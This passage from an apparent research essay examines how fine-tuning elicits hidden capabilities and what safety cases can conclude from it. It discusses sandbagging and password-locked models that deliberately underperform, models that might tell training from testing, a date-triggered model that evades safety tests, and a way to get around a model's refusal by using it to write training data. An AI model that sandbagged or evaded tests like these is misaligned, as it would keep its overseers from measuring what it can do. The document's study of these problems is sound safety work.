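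If demonstrations are poor, adding more may not bring out a model's full ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker Llama model, the locked models did better than that Llama model but often remained well below their real ability, however many demonstrations they received. When the researchers could recognise a good answer but not write one, they could train with rewards instead. This usually worked if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself, but it worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved the problems.

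Training on the wrong tasks can also fail. Examples of reasoning and general programming didn't improve Oak's performance on security exercises, while Cedar, which underperformed broadly, improved on many tasks it hadn't practised. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore performance in either, although similar training had worked in earlier studies.

When there are few tasks, chance partly determines whether training includes any on which the model hides its ability. The fewer tasks the model underperforms on, the more likely training is to miss them all and leave the ability hidden. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, there is a 50% chance that training misses it. If it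 underperforms on three, the chance that training misses all three is about 8%.

Human demonstrators may also be unable to show some skills. Redwood Research points out that a model might do worse by copying people than by using a strategy suited to its own strengths. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so the experts' demonstrations would not have taught them to work this way. Human graders have a similar problem if they can't tell an excellent answer from a good one.

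Finally, a model that can distinguish training from testing might perform well during training and continue to underperform elsewhere. A model might also undermine reward-based training, which relies on the model's own attempts. Taylor and colleagues say both risks need more research. Their sandbagging models had learned a fixed habit and showed no sign of adapting to attempts to elicit their skills.

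### Is "stop underperforming" a simple change?

One reply to these worries is that the model already has the skill, so training only has to switch off the underperformance, which should take about 1 bit of information because it is a choice between two settings. This view is supported by the fact that Cedar and Oak were each unlocked by a single demonstration, and that unlocking spread between passwords.

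But the choice may have more than two options. A language model can imitate writers at many levels of ability, and a demonstration helps select the level as well as the task. An answer from a mediocre programmer may lead the model to write like one. This would explain why more demonstrations from the weaker Llama model didn't bring out the locked models' full ability. It would also explain why skills beyond the demonstrators' own are hard to elicit, even if "do your best" takes very little information to specify, since nobody can supply an example of the model's best.

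The reply also assumes that the example reaches the right switch. Almost any of the tasks would work for Cedar, but Oak needed a security exercise. So the simplicity of the change is a good reason to expect fast unlocking when the tester has a strong demonstration of the task in question. It gives much less reason to treat a failure as evidence of missing knowledge when the tester has only related tasks or weaker demonstrations.

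### How far artificial locks resemble real ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers locked on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to unlock, because training them to perform well whenever the password was present kept the strong behaviour prominent. A naturally hidden skill might be less prominent, and whether the model uses it might depend on context in more complicated ways.

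In Deeb and Roger's experiments, whether knowledge could be recovered depended on how it had entered the model. Gradient difference left the pretrained facts recoverable but apparently removed most of the birth years that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. Evidence from artificial cases can therefore mislead in either direction, because both locks and knowledge added by fine-tuning may be too easy to remove.

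A model can also have a hidden capability that nobody trained it to hide. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one. At a certain point in training, the researchers could get the right image by changing the model's internal representations, but the ordinary prompt still produced the wrong one. With further training, the prompt worked too. The models had therefore learned to combine size and colour before an ordinary prompt could get them to do it.

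The sandbagging audit's result is clear but rests on narrow evidence. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same Llama model, and the tests had definite right answers. A model that decides for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because it may have to reason about the decision in writing, but harder to unlock, because it could respond to the tester's efforts.

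## What can a safety case conclude from the information needed?

If ten examples are enough to fine-tune a model to perform a task at a dangerous level, a safety case can't claim that the model is incapable of that task. If the developer needed a hundred thousand examples, the safety case may still be able to claim that people with far fewer can't get the model to do it. But the developer has to show that those people can't get more examples, find a method that needs fewer, or supply the missing knowledge in some other way.

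### An inability argument, claim by claim

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, which has to show that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

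The first step is to choose risk models, each combining an actor, a method of attack and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. They recommend testing at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because an AI model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

Nobody can safely test the real task, so the developer uses a proxy task instead. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a practice system. The developer then sets a threshold score, ideally by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles.

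The developer also has to argue that the test elicited every capability the actor could elicit. A modest effort may be enough if the actor is unsophisticated, but for a sophisticated actor, Goemans and colleagues expect the developer to add tools, fine-tune the model, and keep improving the tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain.

Applied to fine-tuning, the argument comes down to five claims:

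1. **Task.** Causing the harm requires a certain level of performance on a real task.
2. **Proxy.** A model that scores below the threshold on the test would also fall short on the real task.
3. **Fine-tuned performance.** With a stated amount of data, computation and skill, nobody could fine-tune the model above a certain score.
4. **Resources.** The people of concern have no more than that amount.
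5. **Margin.** The gap between that score and the threshold is large enough to cover errors in the other claims.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If each of the five claims had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would have a 59% chance of holding. To raise that to 95%, each claim would need a chance of about 99%.

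The information needed for fine-tuning affects the third and fourth claims. Goemans and colleagues point out that a nation state might have a private database of software vulnerabilities and could use it to fine-tune a model better than the evaluators did. They propose a more conservative threshold but don't say how conservative it should be. A curve of performance against the amount of training data would help decide that.

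### What people could do and what the model might do

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous performance a person could get by modifying or prompting a model, with a red team standing in for the attackers. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might behave if some input in ordinary use happened to unlock dangerous behaviour. It tests a deliberately pessimistic version of the model in place of the one the developer plans to deploy.

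For human-bounding elicitation, Redwood Research says the developer should compare the labour and skills of its red team with those of likely attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The developer should also compare the data each has, because a larger and more skilled team may still do worse than an attacker with better examples.

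In generalization-bounding elicitation, no attacker supplies examples, so teaching the model something new can make the test misleading. Redwood Research imagines training a model to evade safety tests by responding to a trigger, the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success would be weak evidence of what a deployed model might do without such training. A developer can reduce the problem by making the training tasks less similar to the test tasks, but the model might then underperform only on the test tasks, which the training would not correct.

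A low EDL would also not settle whether fine-tuning elicited the behaviour or taught it. The date rule is so simple that a model could learn it from a few bits, even if it had never followed such a rule before. This ambiguity matters less in human-bounding elicitation, because an attacker who needs only a few bits can succeed either way.

### The same score from ten examples and from 97,000

Suppose a games company sells puzzles written in an invented language with 60,000 words. The meanings are arbitrary, so knowing one word doesn't help with any other. A developer wants to publish a language model, but only if players can't fine-tune it to translate at least 80% of the words. The developer's test is to give the meanings of words picked at random from the dictionary.

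The developer is considering two models. The fluent model learned 80% of the dictionary in pretraining, but answers every question about the language with "I don't know". The blank model has never seen the language. A player has 200 examples, each giving the correct translation of a different word.

| | Fluent model | Blank model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Random examples needed to reach 80% | 10 | About 97,000 |
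| Score with the player's 200 examples | 80% | 0.3% |

The fluent model needs only ten examples because a single habit hides everything it knows. The blank model has to learn 48,000 different words, which takes about 97,000 random examples by the coupon-collector formula (60,000 × ln 5). If the developer repeats the ten examples until both runs have used the same amount of computation, the runs match in computation as well as final score.

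A developer who looked only at those figures would have to reject both models. But the player needs only 10 of the 200 examples to unlock the fluent model, and all 200 teach the blank model only 200 of the 60,000 words. If each word is equally likely to have any of 60,000 meanings, its label carries about 16 bits. The player's 200 examples therefore supply about 3,200 bits, but learning 48,000 words requires about 760,000.

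The information barrier is the least task information from which someone could fine-tune the model to a given performance. The figure of 97,000 examples is not this minimum, because random examples contain repeats and a player who avoids them needs only 48,000.

The puzzles may also use some words much more than others. If the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the 200 most common words make up about half of the text. By fine-tuning the blank model on those words, a player could produce a model that scores 0.3% on the dictionary test but translates half the words in a typical puzzle. About 5,900 well-chosen examples would be enough for 80%. The proxy claim would then fail, because the test weights rare and common words equally.

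### When 200 examples stop being the limit

Publishing the model's parameters, or weights, changes which people the safety case has to consider. If the developer keeps the blank model on its own servers and offers fine-tuning as a service, it can inspect the training examples, limit their number and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, a fan who has the whole dictionary can train the model and share the result, and other players then need no examples. The resource claim therefore has to cover the best-equipped person who might share a fine-tuned version, not just a typical player.

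Published weights also stay available while training methods improve. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively take an open model offline, so the safety case for one needs more foresight. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a red team that matches the entire machine-learning research community. Redwood suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. However, a developer can respond to a bad result only if it still controls the model.

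If examples are for sale, the player is limited by money. At 10 cents each, 48,000 translations would cost $4,800. A developer whose safety case relies on the claim that "novices have only 200 examples" would also have to explain why none of them could spend that much. If nobody who knows the language will sell translations, the developer has a better argument but has to keep checking that this remains true.

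Another model that knows the invented language may also be able to write the examples, producing 48,000 translations quickly and cheaply. If players can freely use that model, publishing the blank one may add little risk, because they could ask the other model to solve the puzzles instead. However, if the other model refuses to translate puzzles but still answers questions about single words, players could use it to train the blank model and get around the refusal.

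A model that doesn't know a language can't supply the meanings of its words, because they are arbitrary. It may still be able to create training examples for a skill such as programming, because a person can run many attempts and keep the programs that pass a set of tests. With reinforcement learning, the person may need only tasks and a way to check the answers. Counting only the worked solutions that people already have would then underestimate their resources for training the model.

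The computation that fine-tuning needs may matter more than the information. If an actor cannot afford a single fine-tuning run, neither model is a threat from that actor, even if one needs only ten examples. Donoway and colleagues note that if a little information can unlock a broad capability, computation may be the main remaining barrier. It is a weak barrier for models that someone can fine-tune for less than $100, as in the filtering experiments described earlier. It may be a stronger one for very large models, or for reinforcement learning that requires millions of attempts.

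### What a high requirement leaves open

A fine-tuning run that needs few examples is direct evidence against an inability argument, even if nobody knows why so few were enough. The evidence for an inability argument is much weaker when a run needs many examples, because another method might need fewer.

The margin should therefore depend on how much a better method could reduce the number of examples needed. The blank model needs 97,000 examples, a seemingly safe 485 times what the player has. Choosing common words reduces this to 5,900 for ordinary text, only 30 times what the player has. The multiplication experiment suggests that, for a real skill, the rest of the margin could also disappear if somebody published a version of the model with the prerequisite skills.

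The developer has a stronger argument if it knows what the model lacks, as with the blank model's arbitrary meanings or a subject filtered out of the pretraining data. But most real skills have connected parts, and a model may work out some parts from others.

A player who has the dictionary could also supply the missing knowledge without fine-tuning, by putting the relevant entries in the prompt or giving the blank model a tool to look them up. This is how O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about a subject missing from their training data. The safety case would then have to show that players can't get the dictionary, however many fine-tuning examples the model needs.

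Testing fine-tuning and tools separately could miss what a model can do with both. Suppose the blank model has a search tool but doesn't know how to use it. Fine-tuning on a few example searches could teach it how, and the tool could then supply the 60,000 meanings. Neither the tool nor the fine-tuning alone would have produced a high score.

Later training can also supply the missing knowledge. If the developer releases an update trained on a fan forum that discusses the language, the safety case for the original doesn't cover the new version. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in other safety-critical industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until its retirement. A case based on missing information particularly needs to be updated during that time, because the information may become public without any change to the model.

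### A worst-case test of open weights

OpenAI applied human-bounding elicitation before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a setting where it could write and run code. The fine-tuned versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" capability level in both areas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at that level.

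OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the tests. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached that level, even with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack". The second was whether publishing the weights would significantly advance open models' biology capabilities. On most evaluations, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to those capabilities, and they report that the results contributed to the decision to publish it.

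OpenAI didn't need to separate elicitation from teaching to reach this conclusion. If a well-equipped team uses every method it has and the model still falls short, the result applies to attackers with no better data, methods or computation, whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches one. The distinction would have mattered if the model had reached the High level, because OpenAI would then have needed to know whether a novice could repeat the result with a few examples or it depended on the company's own tasks and training system.

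The distinction also affects how long the result stays valid. If gpt-oss lacked knowledge, the developer would have reason to repeat the test when new sources of data appear, such as newer models that might be able to write the missing training examples. If it already had the knowledge and OpenAI's training failed to bring it out, the reason to retest would be new training methods, because a better method might need hardly any new data.

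### Could early training forecast the ceiling?

A developer can't try every dataset an attacker might use, so it would help to use a small run to forecast the best achievable performance. Donoway and colleagues ask whether EDL curves could make this possible, but leave the question open. If total EDL approached its limit predictably, the early part of the curve might show how much the model could eventually improve.

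Their coupon-collector model shows why this may be difficult. Suppose two tasks each start with a loss of 10 bits. The first has 100 concepts, and learning one reduces the loss on that concept to 5 bits. The second has 200 concepts, and learning one reduces the loss on it to zero.

| Random examples | Task | Test loss | Total EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 concepts | 9.1 bits | 9 bits |
| 20 | 200 concepts | 9.0 bits | 9 bits |
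| 200 | 100 concepts | 5.7 bits | 297 bits |
| 200 | 200 concepts | 3.7 bits | 528 bits |

After 20 examples, the two runs look almost the same. This is because the EDL curve early in training mainly reflects the loss saved per concept divided by the number of concepts, and this ratio is the same for both tasks. The loss will eventually fall to 5 bits on the first task and zero on the second, while total EDL will approach 500 bits on the first and 2,000 bits on the second.

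The losses on individual labels contain more information than the total. When a concept appears for the second time, the loss on its label is 5 bits in the first task and zero in the second. But 20 random examples will include only about two repeats in the first task and one in the second. A tester could add repeats, but would need to know which examples share a concept. Even then, the forecast would apply only to the chosen training method and the concepts in the dataset.

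*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* approaches the problem using results from thousands of models instead of the early training of one. The researchers collected about 5,000 existing evaluations and added more than 2,000 of their own. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at a given amount of pretraining computation. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, that score was 83% on a test of instruction following and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

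They checked the method by fitting a boundary to models from one period and testing it on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, new models exceeded the boundary more often than intended, and the boundary kept rising. Pretraining computation alone was therefore not enough to forecast mathematical performance, perhaps because post-training methods were improving quickly.

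If a model scores far below the boundary for models with similar pretraining, the developer may not have brought out all of its ability. But the boundary is too weak to support an inability claim by itself. By design, about 2% of models exceed it, and a safety case has to account for those models. In the main tests, each forecast covered only about three months, whereas published weights may remain in use for years.

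The models in the study also came from developers with many different aims, few of whom would have tried to maximise one dangerous skill. The researchers acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the boundary without more pretraining computation. The boundary doesn't separate elicitation from teaching, because it includes whatever information each developer added after pretraining. EDL measures that information for a particular run but doesn't predict the best possible score, so neither method can replace the other.

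### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. This is the right way to read a single test, but an inability argument needs a ceiling on what the model can do.

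OpenAI tries to account for the gap with safety margins. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. It also records foreseeable changes that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. For a model that lacks certain knowledge, those changes could include someone publishing a suitable fine-tuning dataset or releasing another model that can write one.

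The framework's criteria for accepting risk don't distinguish between eliciting a capability and teaching it, or include the number of examples needed. Its risk tiers do identify some of the people who might benefit. The second biological and chemical tier, for example, covers meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background. A developer could add the number of examples to such a tier by stating how many suitable ones a novice is likely to have, and what the model can do after the best available training on them.

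OpenAI has since begun to apply safety cases to training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

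OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The reported protections include isolated computers during research, and classifiers and misuse investigations after release.

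Most of these protections work only while OpenAI runs the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers and monitoring, so a safety case for published weights relies much more on what the model can't do, even after fine-tuning.

OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about computer attacks for its most capable models. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework is changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety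 rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

A safety case for Astra therefore has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, which Goemans and colleagues call control, or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could cause harm, which they call trustworthiness. The amount of information needed for fine-tuning still matters to such a case, because a developer that lets customers fine-tune a model like this has to know how few examples would be enough to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.
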